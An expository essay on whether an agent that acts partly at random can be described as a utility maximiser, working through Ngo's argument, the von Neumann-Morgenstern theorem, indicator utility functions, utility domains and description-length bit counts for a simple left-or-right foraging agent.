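# Describing an agent with many random actions as a utility maximiser, and what the description costs

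## The claim about random actions and the ideas it uses

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, histories or actions, where a higher number means more preferred. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe agents such as people, firms, animals and computer programs. An agent is a utility maximiser if it always takes an action that leads to the highest number available, or to the highest number on average when the result is uncertain. The description concerns behaviour. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility. They need not calculate it or even have the concept.

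That makes the description easy to apply, perhaps too easy, and agents that do many things at random are a good test of it. In 2020 Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes on AI safety, posted a short argument on the forum LessWrong that such agents can count as utility maximisers only if one accepts something absurd. He was answering the claim that "most" utility functions lead an agent to pursue the same instrumental goals, meaning things worth having as a means to almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the version for power, that agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek it, at least if they are instrumentally rational. Ngo thought that a lot depends on how one counts utility functions, and he offered an opposing intuition, though he did not expect it to persuade most people who make the claim.

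Intuitively, if a non-negligible share of an agent's actions are random, any simple utility function proposed for it will eventually rank another action above the one the agent takes, which makes the proposal false. So only an extremely complex function can fit everything the agent did. Because longer runs contain more random actions, the function must become more complex as the run gets longer, however simple the agent is.

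Ngo accepted that a fitting utility function exists. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he had already broadly sided with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who held that one can rationalise any behaviour, meaning one can find a utility function whose expectation that behaviour maximises. Ngo confirmed in the discussion under his post that he meant random actions that don't help the agent. Random actions can help in other cases, such as rock-paper-scissors against a tough opponent, where the best play is to throw at random. Random throws there are no evidence against the hypothesis that the player wants to win.

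### An agent that goes left or right

Suppose that at every step food appears on the left or the right, in plain view and with equal chance, and an agent moves left or right. On average, it moves towards the food on 80% of steps. On the other 20%, it ignores the food and tosses a fair coin to choose a direction. Half of the coin tosses send it towards the food anyway, so 20% of its actions are random but only 10% look like mistakes.

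The *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far, such as "food left, went left, food right, went left". A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in every situation, where a situation is a history that ends with a new observation. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy gives the probability of each possible action. This agent's policy is stochastic because it goes towards the food with 90% probability and away from it with 10% probability, whatever happened earlier.

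A policy covers many more situations than a run does. In three steps the agent can face 42 different situations (2 at the first step, 8 at the second and 32 at the third). A deterministic policy picks left or right in each of them, so there are $2^{42}$ such policies, over four trillion. A three-step run passes through only three of the 42 situations. Ngo's argument is about observed behaviour, so it concerns the run. The policy behind the run may have a very short description, as it does here.

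The natural utility function for this agent gives one point for every step that ends at the food. Under this function, the best action is always to move towards the food. The chance that the agent has taken the best action at every one of its first $n$ steps is $0.9^n$, which is about 35% for ten steps, half a percent for fifty, and roughly one in 38,000 for a hundred.

Would some other simple function do better? Whatever action a function recommends at a given step, the agent takes the other one with a probability of at least 10%. So any function that somebody writes down before the run survives $n$ steps with probability at most $0.9^n$. There are fewer than $2^k$ computer programs shorter than $k$ binary digits, and hence fewer than $2^k$ utility functions that such programs can specify. The chance that even one of them survives is therefore at most

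$$2^k \times 0.9^n.$$

If $k$ is fixed, this goes to zero as the run gets longer. With $k = 20$, about a million candidate functions, and a run of 200 steps, it is already below one in a thousand. To keep a survivor in the pool, $k$ has to increase with $n$, which is Ngo's last step.

The calculation assumes that exactly one action maximises the utility function at each step. If a function gives everything the same utility, both actions are always optimal, so any sequence of actions fits it, and it is about as simple as a function can be. Ngo's argument has to exclude this function, along with functions that are indifferent nearly everywhere. This seems reasonable, since total indifference fits a stone as well as it fits the agent, but it means that the claim "only a very complex function fits" applies only to functions that rank one action above the other.

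### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does and does not establish

So far the agent could see exactly what each move would bring. Suppose the light is poor and the food is on the left with probability 0.7. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

If reaching the food has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, going left has an expected utility of 0.7 and going right 0.3. The probabilities may be the agent's degrees of belief or objective chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*.

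People who say that every rational agent has a utility function usually have the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in mind. abramdemski's *VNM Theorem* starts with a set of outcomes and builds gambles from them. Each outcome is a gamble, and so is any probability distribution over finitely many gambles. The agent has preferences between gambles, and the theorem assumes that these meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two gambles, ties allowed (completeness). If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C (continuity). Mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into each of two gambles doesn't change how the agent ranks them (independence). If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function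 that represents the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its companion entry on rivals to expected utility, defines this to mean that the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another if and only if the first has at least as high an expected utility.

The theorem starts from preferences, but we observe only a run of lefts and rights. Shah makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The theorem assumes that the agent uses probabilities and has a preference ordering over outcomes. There are good reasons to expect a good reasoner to use probabilities, but he sees little reason to assume it has a preference ordering. His examples include a robot that just twitches and an agent with a random policy. The theorem also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome or limit how complicated $u$ may be.

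Suppose the left-or-right agent goes left when food is on the left at step 7, then goes right when food is on the left again at step 8. If the only outcomes are "food" and "no food", it has chosen each over the other. Either it is indifferent between them or it has no stable preference, and no utility function that ranks one above the other fits both choices. The axioms allow us to keep describing the agent as a utility maximiser by treating "food at step 7" and "food at step 8" as different outcomes with different utilities. But if we do this for every step, the utility function just records what the agent did and no longer describes a preference for food.

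Nor can an expected-utility maximiser easily explain why it tosses coins in the first place. If it goes left with probability $p$ and right otherwise, its expected utility is $p \cdot EU(\text{left}) + (1-p) \cdot EU(\text{right})$, which always lies between the two and so never beats the better one. In a world that doesn't react to the agent's policy, randomising is at best harmless, and that only when the options tie. (An opponent who can learn the policy and exploit it is another matter, hence rock-paper-scissors.)

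### Bits, description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The complexity in "incredibly complex" can be measured in bits. A *bit* is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With $k$ bits, one can pick out one of $2^k$ possibilities. More generally, an event to which a hypothesis assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to record in a code built for that hypothesis, so a fair coin toss takes one bit and a one-in-eight event takes three. Writing down a sequence of a hundred lefts and rights without a hypothesis takes a hundred bits.

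The *description length* of some data under a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then to state the data given the hypothesis. If the agent always went to the food, anyone who knew where the food was could work out every action from the hypothesis "it goes to the food", and the data would need no further bits. If the agent made ten exceptions in a hundred steps, those exceptions would have to be recorded separately. A utility function that includes the exceptions in its definition moves them into the hypothesis, where they still take bits to state.

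The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, in a fixed programming language. A sequence of a million alternating lefts and rights has a very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical sequence of coin tosses has a complexity close to its own length, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. Fewer than one in 500 of all sequences of 100 bits have a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. No general procedure computes $K$, so in practice people use a particular code, which gives an upper bound.

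The choice of language matters, though only up to a point. If $A$ and $B$ are two general-purpose programming languages, then

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. The constant is the same for every $x$. For a run of ten actions it can swamp everything else, and arguments about which of two descriptions is simpler may come down to taste. Over a million actions it hardly matters. One can of course cheat, by watching the run first and then inventing a language in which a single symbol stands for it. So the language has to come before the data. Once somebody has fixed it, Ngo's claim about growth holds in any of them, provided that the randomness is real.

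One reader of Ngo's post objected that an agent acting at random can't be simple, since randomness is complicated more or less by definition. Ngo called this a bit nitpicky. The agent is simple given access to a source of random numbers, and the rule "return true half the time" takes one line. I think Ngo meant the rule, which has low complexity, while the reader meant the sequence it produces, which has high complexity.

 

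That difference gives Ngo's argument its force. *Against Instrumental Convergence* makes a related complaint, that the utility functions one can find for any agent merely encode its decision algorithm and are no less complex than the agent itself. For a deterministic agent in a known environment, they need not be much more complex either, because "1 for doing what this program does, 0 otherwise" is about as long as the program. If the agent acts on real coin tosses, its program can still be a few lines long, but a function that singles out what the agent in fact did must also contain the results of the tosses, which makes it more complex than the program.

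Complexity also offers one way to define "most utility functions". Arbital's *Random utility function* describes drawing a function at random with weight $2^{-K(U)}$, so that each additional bit halves its weight (the entry allows for amendments, for example to stop extremely simple programs from taking almost all of the probability). A function that needs a hundred more bits than another gets $2^{-100}$ times its weight, so the very complex functions that fit a long random run of actions get almost no weight. If every possible table of numbers over long histories gets equal weight instead, nearly all of the functions are that complex. Ngo was right that it depends on how you count, whatever one makes of the dispute over instrumental goals.

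### Whether a description exists, and whether it is any use

The left-or-right agent can trivially be described as a utility maximiser with the indicator utility function, which gives 1 to whatever the agent in fact does and 0 to everything else. But this description doesn't help predict the agent's next action. After a hundred steps, one such function gives 1 to the observed run followed by a left, and another gives 1 to the same run followed by a right. Both fit the hundred steps perfectly, and nothing in the data favours either one's prediction for step 101.

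Much of the confusion about utility maximisation comes from mixing up the question of what behaviour follows from a simple utility function with the question of whether some utility function fits a given behaviour. Only a narrow class of agents maximises a given simple utility function, and assuming that an agent does so yields some risky predictions. But some utility function fits any behaviour, so finding one is uninformative. The theorem establishes only this universal claim, which doesn't support reasoning as though every agent belonged to the narrow class.

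Ngo expected the reply that we need a theory of how to describe limited agents anyway, because no real agent has unlimited powers of thought. With such a theory, we could describe the random agent as maximising a simple function $U$ subject to the constraint that X% of its actions are random. For the left-or-right agent, $U$ is the number of steps that end at the food and X is 20. This description fits on one line however long the run is, and it gives a 90% probability that step 101 will be towards the food.

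The amended description is a clear improvement for this agent. However, it gives the probabilities of the tosses but not their results, so anyone who wants to reproduce the exact run must still specify the results, now outside the utility function. If X is 100, the description fits a pure coin-tosser whatever $U$ is, so the utility function contributes nothing. Somewhere between 20 and 100 the utility function stops being worth including, but Ngo's argument doesn't show where.

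Finding it takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to fix the domain, meaning what the utility function may refer to, because a function that can refer to step numbers or coin tosses can fit things that a function of food alone can't. The next is to count the bits in the description. The count depends on the kind of randomness the agent shows, since tossing coins at a constant rate and erring only when little is at stake require different added clauses. The goal must then explain the behaviour better than other explanations and plain chance do. Ngo's original question, what else one may expect from an agent that the description fits, arises only if the description passes all these steps.

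## What the utility function is allowed to refer to

Whether a utility function fits the left-or-right agent depends on the function's *domain*, the things it assigns numbers to. These could be whole histories, single steps, or only how a run ends. Every run fits some function if the domain is wide enough, but with a narrow domain, most runs fit only functions that are indifferent between left and right at some step.

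### The indicator construction

One very wide domain contains every pair of a history $h$, ending with the newest observation, and an action $a$ that could follow it. For an agent with a deterministic policy, the indicator utility function on this domain is

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent takes } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the food appears left, left and right, and the agent goes left, right and right. After "food left", the function gives 1 to going left. After "food left, went left, food left", it gives 1 to going right, because that is what the agent did, even though it missed the food. At the third step it gives 1 to going right. The agent scores three points, the maximum for three steps. An agent that always went to the food would have lost a point at step 2 by going left.

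The run passes through only three of the 42 possible situations, so it fixes only three entries of the function. The other 39 can each be 0 or 1, so $2^{39}$ indicator functions, about 550 billion, fit the run equally well. Normally the agent's program would determine the remaining entries, but this agent tosses coins, so "the action the agent takes after $h$" is undefined until the coin has landed.

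The construction has appeared several times. A draft of Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) uses it in a proof about O-maximisers (observation-utility maximisers in the published paper), which are agents that maximise the expected utility of their whole history of interaction. Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to show that all O-maximisers behave in some characteristic way, but he couldn't because every agent is an O-maximiser. To prove this, he assigned utility 1 to any history in which every action is the one the agent's program $A$ would have output at that point, and 0 to every other history.

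Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, thought Dewey was doing exactly what Tyler had done. (Welch and Tyler (2011) were already discussing Dewey's paper in a newsgroup that April.) Tyler described a wrapper around an existing program. At each moment, the wrapper lists the possible actions, runs the program, assigns 1 to the action the program outputs and 0 to the rest, and performs the action with the highest number. Shah used the formula above in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Both Shah and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* note that others had made the observation before him.

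These versions differ in a way that matters if a run can end early. Suppose a program makes its agent walk off a cliff at step 5 of a possible 100. If each step that matches the program earns one point, the agent earns five. Another agent could copy it for four steps, turn round at the edge, and then do whatever the program would do from there. If the program would then keep walking safely, the copy earns 99 points, so the original isn't optimal for its own indicator function. Dewey's all-or-nothing version avoids this because an agent that departs from the program even once scores zero. When a commenter raised the problem, Shah said he had been assuming runs that never end, where either version works.

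Tyler's readers objected to the wrapper. One said that it chooses an action by running the program, labels that action 1, and then performs it, so the last two steps are irrelevant. Another said that it isn't a model at all, since one has to know the action before one can work out its utility. Tyler replied that without those steps it wouldn't be a utility maximiser, and the point was to show that a utility maximiser can imitate any computable agent. He also thought that a common format helps in comparing agents of different kinds. It may, but it adds no predictions. The wrapper only adds a label to the program's output, so it predicts exactly as well as the program does.

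Shah's twitching robot, which nobody would say has a goal, illustrates the same point. It is a random number generator wired to motor controls, and it doesn't calculate utilities. One commenter wondered whether the robot might still try to gain control of resources, since it couldn't twitch if it broke down. Shah answered that a robot powered by random numbers wouldn't. If it breaks down, it must have been maximising a utility function that assigned 1 to breaking down at that exact moment.

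Requiring utility to attach to consequences and not to actions doesn't block the construction unless one also specifies how finely the consequences may be described. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

### What narrower domains rule out

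One of Tyler's critics described a mind that picks A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. If the domain contains only A, B and C, a function that makes each choice uniquely best would need

$$U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A),$$

which is impossible. If the domain contains items such as "A, when the offer was A or B", there are six numbers to choose and no conflict between them. The critic complained that this just writes the mind's decision rule into the utility function. Tyler thought that the domain obviously has to include what the agent observes and remembers. Otherwise a utility function couldn't even express the preference of somebody who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich and would like jam next. He was right that people have such preferences, so a narrower domain excludes some perfectly sensible agents along with the silly ones.

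For the left-or-right agent, a natural narrow domain contains the current state (where the food is) and the action. Suppose the food is on the left at steps 7 and 8, and the agent goes left at step 7 and right at step 8. A utility function on this domain fits that behaviour only if it gives both moves the same utility when the food is on the left. If the agent has missed only when the food was on the left, the function can still rank eating above not eating when the food is on the right.

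(The argument is this short because the agent's moves don't affect where food appears next. Where moves have later effects, the time left may matter too. An animal might walk past a berry in the morning to reach a richer bush, then eat the same berry at dusk because it can't reach the bush before dark. For such an animal, the state has to include the time.)

Utility can also depend only on the final outcome, such as the number of meals after ten steps. The agent can see the food, so it can reach any total from zero to ten. If utility peaks at ten meals, going to the food is the only best action at every step, and if it peaks at zero, avoiding the food is. But an agent that ends with nine meals could have missed the food at any one of the ten steps. All ten sequences have the same utility, so no function of the total explains why the agent missed at step 3 rather than at another step.

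One can still claim that the agent wanted exactly nine meals. This will often fit, because the left-or-right agent gets exactly nine in about 39% of ten-step runs. But the claim implies that an agent that has missed once won't miss again, and this agent still has a 10% chance of missing at each later step.

For a given sequence of food positions, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to go left or right over ten steps. If food appears on each side at least once, the number of them that some function makes uniquely best depends on the domain:

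| What utility may depend on | Action sequences that can be uniquely best |
|---|---|
| The whole history, or the step number and the action | 1,024 |
| The position of the food and the action | 4 |
| The number of meals at the end | 2 |

The four sequences in the middle row are always going to the food, always avoiding it, always going left and always going right. More generally, if a function distinguishes $m$ situations, at most $2^m$ sequences can be uniquely best, because the agent must act the same way whenever a situation recurs. If a run's $n$ steps pass through $n$ different situations, no sequence is ruled out. This is always the case in the domain of whole histories, where no situation recurs because every step makes the history longer.

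A utility function defined over "states" or "outcomes" can still have a broad domain. If the agent walks through fresh snow, its footprints may record every step, and a function of the final state can then pick out a whole run. One of Shah's commenters therefore proposed considering only functions of the world state, in a setting where the state contains no log of the agent's actions. The commenter didn't think the indicator construction works there. Shah replied that he would first want to know why the agent should have preferences over world states at all. There may well be good reasons, such as people wanting to build agents that pursue goals, but the argument then depends on those reasons, which don't come from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. He also thought that snapshots of the world can't capture everything we might care about.

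Philosophers have a version of this problem for people. If Anna picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, one can always say that the banana she turned down on Monday wasn't the same option as the banana she took on Tuesday. Distinguishing outcomes this way is called *fine individuation*, and it risks making the axioms trivial, because no behaviour could violate them. One suggested remedy is to ask Anna whether she was treating the two bananas as different, which might work for her but not for a twitching robot.

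### The constant function and the uniqueness condition

A constant utility function can be defined on any domain. It makes every action optimal, so it fits any run and predicts nothing.

One can get a prediction from this utility function by adding a rule for ties, for instance that the agent tosses a fair coin when it is indifferent. Together they give a 50% probability of a move towards the food, where the true figure is 90%. The 50% comes entirely from the coin rule and would be the same without the utility function.

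To keep such functions out, Ngo's claim needs the condition that the observed action be *uniquely* best. If the agent takes $a_t$ after history $h_t$, then

$$EU(a_t \mid h_t) > EU(a \mid h_t) \quad \text{for every other available action } a.$$

It isn't enough to exclude the constant function by name. A function that gives one point for food at step 1 and ignores everything afterwards isn't constant, and it fits 90% of this agent's runs, however long they are. On the other hand, Ngo doesn't need the inequality to hold at every single step. Suppose a function written down in advance ranks one action above the other on at least a share $q$ of the steps. At each of those steps, the agent contradicts it with a probability of at least 10%, so the function survives $n$ steps with probability at most

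$$0.9^{qn}.$$

For any fixed $q$ above zero, the bound still goes to zero as the run gets longer. If $q$ is a tenth, the bound after a thousand steps is the same as after a hundred steps without ties. So the argument still works when the function is indifferent between actions at many steps, as long as it keeps ranking them at some steady rate.

### Notes about how an action came about

One reader of Ngo's post agreed that if a utility function is defined over raw actions, only a complicated one matches the behaviour, even though a simple process generates it. But the reader argued that if the record of actions can also include notes, such as "this action was generated randomly", a utility function can simply count the notes, which makes it about as simple as the process that generates the actions. The reader didn't think that attaching notes adds much more complexity than dividing the world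 into agents and actions, which everyone in the discussion had already done.

For the left-or-right agent, such a function could give one point to each step on which the agent either reaches the food or tosses its coin. It takes one line to write and fits runs of any length. However, it fits the random steps by giving left and right the same point after a toss, so the observed direction isn't uniquely best. It also doesn't account for how often the agent tosses its coin, because an agent that tossed at every step would score just as well.

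Adding the output of the agent's random source to the domain does meet the uniqueness condition. Suppose the agent chooses by rolling a ten-sided die. On 1 to 8 it goes to the food, on 9 it goes left, and on 10 it goes right. From the outside, it behaves as it did with the coin. If the history includes the rolls, the policy is deterministic, and a utility function that gives one point for taking the action assigned to the roll makes every action the agent takes uniquely best. Another reader made this point about any external source of random numbers. Ngo's claim is therefore false in this domain and holds only if the utility function can't refer to the random source.

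Ngo replied to the proposal about notes that randomness is only one of many things that can drive an agent. An agent could follow moral rules regardless of the results, or choose actions in alphabetical order. Each would need its own kind of note, and in the end the notes would have to describe every algorithm an agent could be running, which he thought would be very complicated. If one has to do all that to keep talking about utility functions, he thought, one might as well admit that they are a broken abstraction and study the algorithms directly, just as one would study a set of Python programs without first translating them into utility functions.

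The reader had already conceded that the number of possible utility functions explodes once notes are allowed, but thought that this only matches an explosion in the number of possible programs. Even in a simple game, there are many more Python programs than policies. This is a fair reply to a complaint about the number of functions, but it doesn't answer Ngo's other complaint, that the utility function has become a second copy of the program.

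The reader later asked instead whether a utility function has to concern consequences or may concern any proposition. For a bot that must never do wrong, listing all the consequences that count as its being innocent would be very laborious. The function "zero minus the badness of the sins committed" is short, and about as simple as a description of a bot that takes random actions that aren't sins, since both need the same list of sins. The reader still favoured not allowing such functions in general. Utility maximisers are interesting because they work backwards, from how desirable the expected consequences are to how desirable the action is. A function that rewards an action for having come from a coin toss doesn't describe any such reasoning. The reader and Ngo more or less agreed on this.

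### Restricting the functions as well as the domain

Even a narrow domain can admit very strange functions. Take money. The economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that shows people violating expected utility. In one, they can have a million pounds for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, they choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the sure million but prefer the 10% chance of five million to the 11% chance of one. If nothing has a utility of 0, the sure million requires

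$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}),$$

and the other preference requires the opposite.

So a utility function of money alone can fail to fit an agent's choices. But if the choices happen on different days, letting utility also depend on the day removes the contradiction, because each day then has its own function of money. Even a function of money alone may assign very different values to £1, £1.01 and £1.02, so a set of choices in which no amount appears twice rules out very little.

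This suggests limiting utility functions to smooth functions of a few resources that last over time and keep roughly the same value. For the left-or-right agent, let $w_t$ be the value of a meal at step $t$, so that it is best to go to the food when $w_t$ is positive and to avoid it when $w_t$ is negative. To fit every miss, $w_t$ has to jump back and forth between positive and negative, which smoothness would forbid.

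Limiting the size of jumps in $w_t$ rules nothing out unless the stakes also have a minimum size. Suppose $w_t$ may change by at most $d$ from one step to the next. A function that flips between $+d/2$ and $-d/2$ whenever the record requires it satisfies this limit and fits every run. Such small values are enough because multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant changes no choices. But if every meal must have a utility of at least $d$ or at most $-d$, changing sign takes a jump of at least $2d$, so no function that fits a miss after a meal is allowed.

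A better condition than smoothness is that, for every function in the permitted class, the agent's actions must systematically change the utility it can expect. Whether they do depends on both the function and the available actions. Imagine someone who cares only about the denominator of their bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms, and wants it as large as possible. They would prefer 5/9 to 3/4 and be indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9. This preference is far from smooth, and in ordinary life it would hardly constrain what they do. But it would constrain them a good deal if their only available actions multiplied the balance by various fractions. The condition excludes the constant function, but it doesn't guarantee that the class rules out any behaviour. The indicator functions satisfy it, for instance, because a wrong move always loses a point.

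For the left-or-right agent, the class of functions that always value more meals above fewer meets the condition and rules out some behaviour. Every move affects the number of meals, so choosing the food is optimal at every step under every function in the class. The agent's first miss therefore refutes all of them. A description that keeps a utility function from this class has to account for the misses in some other way.

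## Counting the cost of explaining random actions

One can either write each of the agent's misses into the utility function as an exception, or keep the function simple and allow the agent to make errors. Ngo's claim is about the first approach and follows from a short proof. Comparing the two approaches requires counting the bits each one uses.

### Why the utility function is as complex as the actions

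Let $a$ be the agent's first $n$ actions, and let $E$ be a full description of its environment, which here is little more than a list of where the food appeared. Suppose every action in $a$ was the uniquely best one at the time under the utility function $U$. Then anyone who has $U$, $E$ and $n$ can work out $a$ without having watched the agent. They calculate the expected utility of going left and of going right at step 1, and write down the better action. They add that action and the next observation to the history, and repeat this through step $n$.

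A computer program can follow this procedure, provided that the utilities and probabilities are computable, and the same program works for every utility function. If it is $c$ bits long, joining it to the shortest program for $U$ gives a program for $a$. Hence

$$K(a \mid E, n) \le K(U) + c,$$

where $K(a \mid E, n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $a$ when it receives $E$ and $n$ as inputs. Rearranging gives

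$$K(U) \ge K(a \mid E, n) - c.$$

So the utility function is at least as complex as the actions, up to an additive constant that depends on neither $U$ nor $n$. A simple utility function therefore can't fit actions that no short program outputs.

The proof uses the uniqueness condition at every step. When two actions tie, the program can't determine which one the agent took without an extra bit. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on when a purpose describes an agent better than a procedure does, counts these extra bits. It adds the length of the utility function to the average number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that are optimal under that function. For a constant function, the second number is nearly the full length of a description of the behaviour. This seems a neater way to handle such functions than banning them.

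The proof also needs the environment to be known. Suppose food appears at random on the left or right, and an agent always goes to it. The agent's moves look exactly like coin tosses, and no short program can output them without further input, yet the simple utility function "one point per meal" fits them perfectly. The complexity comes from the food positions. Given a list of those positions, a one-line program outputs the moves, so the lower bound on $K(U)$ is close to zero.

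Someone who already knows the environment can always write an agent's list of actions into an indicator function, so the simplest utility function that fits the actions is at most a constant more complex than the list. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* uses this upper bound to define an agent's *telos* as the complexity of its behaviour, plus the constant, minus the complexity of its simplest utility function. According to the essay, a machine that maximises paperclips should have an enormous telos, because its behaviour is intricate but its goal can be described briefly.

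But if a program can do the maximising in a known environment, the gap can't be enormous, because "maximise this function" is a short description of the behaviour. The essay's agents are an exception, since they predict by Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no program can fully carry out. For real machines, the gap appears only if one also counts computing time, because an exhaustive search takes little code but is too slow to be practical, while a program that makes good choices quickly may be very long.

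### A thousand steps with a hundred misses

Suppose the left-or-right agent makes 1,000 moves and misses the food on 100 of them, its average number of misses. Anyone who knows nothing about the agent needs 1,000 bits to write down its moves.

Now take the goal "reach the food" and patch it with every exception. One first states how many misses there were. The number lies between 0 and 1,000, so this takes $\log_2 1001$, or about 10 bits. One then states which steps they were. The number of ways to place 100 misses among 1,000 steps is

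$$\binom{1000}{100} \approx 2^{464},$$

so picking out the right one takes about 464 bits. The exceptions cost 474 bits altogether. If the goal itself takes 50 bits, the patched utility function costs 524.

A cleverer programmer almost certainly couldn't find a much shorter program. Given that there were 100 misses, every arrangement of them is equally likely. There are fewer than $2^{444}$ programs shorter than 444 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in a million has such a program. By the proof above, a function that fits a typical arrangement therefore takes at least $444 - c$ bits to describe.

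At this length, though, the constant is a problem, because a maximising program in an ordinary programming language may well take more than 444 bits, which would make the bound vacuous. For a run of a million steps with 100,000 misses, the exceptions take about 469,000 bits, and no plausible constant makes much difference.

A theorem on turning random functions into deterministic ones gives nearly the same figure from the other direction. Epstein (2023), in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, considers a random function $F$ and a finite record $S$ of its inputs and outputs. He proves that some deterministic function $G$ matches the whole record and, up to much smaller terms, satisfies

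$$K(G) < K(F) - \log_2 \Pr[F(S)] + I(S;\mathcal{H}).$$

The last term is the information that the record contains about which computer programs eventually halt. Records from an ordinary random source hardly ever contain more than a few bits of it. For the left-or-right agent, $F$ is its stochastic policy, and the probability of any particular run with 100 misses is

$$0.9^{900} \times 0.1^{100} \approx 2^{-469}.$$

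So a deterministic policy that reproduces the run costs about as much as the agent's own program plus 469 bits. (This is five bits more than the positions alone, because the chance of getting exactly 100 misses is only about 4%.)

The other way to deal with the misses is to leave the goal alone and add a *noise model*, a rule that says how often, and in what way, the agent departs from the best action. Here the rule is that it misses at some constant but unknown rate, whatever is at stake. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset, then after $k$ misses in $n$ steps, the probability of a miss on the next step is

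$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Each move costs minus the logarithm of the probability it had just before it happened. For the whole run, these costs add up to

$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k},$$

which is exactly what the list of exceptions costs. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, derive this identity. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the hypothesis with the smallest total cost.) The total is therefore 524 bits again, with the bits in a different place:

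| Description of the run | Bits in the utility function | Bits outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list of moves | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Goal patched with every exception | 524 | 0 | 524 |
| Goal with a noise model | 50 | 474 | 524 |

Other sensible codes give similar numbers. The simplest one that Boullé and colleagues discuss encodes the miss rate first and then each move at that fixed rate, which takes 479 bits here. If only nine rates are allowed, from 10% to 90%, naming one takes 3.2 bits and the total falls to 472, though this is partly luck because 10% is on the list. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* says more generally that choosing from a fixed list of codes adds a negligible number of bits unless the run is very short.

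The patched goal and the goal with noise take equally many bits to describe, but only the second gives a sensible prediction for step 1,001: a move towards the food with probability 901/1,002. The patched function's list of exceptions stops at step 1,000. After that, the function either makes no prediction or predicts a move towards the food every time, in which case its first error comes after ten more steps on average. If the agent runs for another thousand steps, the patched function needs roughly another 470 bits, while the goal and the noise model stay the same.

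Ngo was therefore right that the utility function becomes incredibly complex if it has to explain every action. But any description needs these bits to record a random run, and we can choose whether to put them in the utility function.

### How much randomness is too much

A goal *pays* if stating it and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than the bare list of moves. If the goal costs $G$ bits, the condition for two options per step is

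$$G + \log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k} < n.$$

With 100 misses in 1,000 steps, describing the agent by a goal and its misses is shorter than the bare list of actions as long as the goal takes at most 525 bits. With a 50-bit goal, the description is shorter for up to 363 misses, or about 36% of the steps.

Since only half of the coin tosses are misses, a miss rate of 36% means that about 73% of the actions are random. But that answer holds only for 1,000 steps and a goal of 50 bits. With a longer run, the same goal can pay at a higher miss rate:

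| Share of misses | Steps before a 50-bit goal pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 100 |
| 25% | about 290 |
| 40% | about 1,900 |
| 45% | about 7,800 |
| 49% | about 200,000 |
| 50% | never |

The required run length rises steeply near 50% because each step saves so little. If the miss rate differs from one half by $d$, describing the agent by its goal saves roughly $2.9\,d^2$ bits per step. At a miss rate of 45% this is 0.007 bits, so it takes thousands of steps to offset the 50 bits. Halving the distance from 50% makes the required run about four times as long.

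At exactly 50%, the goal saves nothing per step. Over 1,000 steps, the goal and its exceptions take about 1,055 bits, 55 more than the bare list. A coin-tosser might hit the food unusually often by luck, but the chance that it ever does so often enough for a 50-bit goal to shorten the description is less than one in a quadrillion, however long it runs.

The more bits it takes to specify the goal, the fewer misses the description can tolerate. Over 1,000 steps, a 20-bit goal shortens the description if at most about 41% of the actions are misses. The limit falls to 31% for a 100-bit goal and 24% for a 200-bit goal. One way to set the number of bits is to agree on a numbered list of goals before the run, with the simplest first. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a code that takes $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits to name item $k$ on an endless list. Under this code,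 a 50-bit goal is roughly number 24 million, so a goal found by searching through millions of others takes many more bits to name than one near the start of the list.

The limit of 50% applies only when there are two options. Suppose food can appear in any of four directions, and the agent misses it half the time, going in each of the other three directions equally often. A bare list of 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits. Stating which moves were misses takes about 1,005 bits, stating the wrong direction taken on each of the 500 misses takes another 792, and stating the goal takes 50. The total is 1,847 bits, so using the goal still saves about 150. With four options, using the goal saves bits over a long enough run unless the agent misses three times out of four, as it would by chance.

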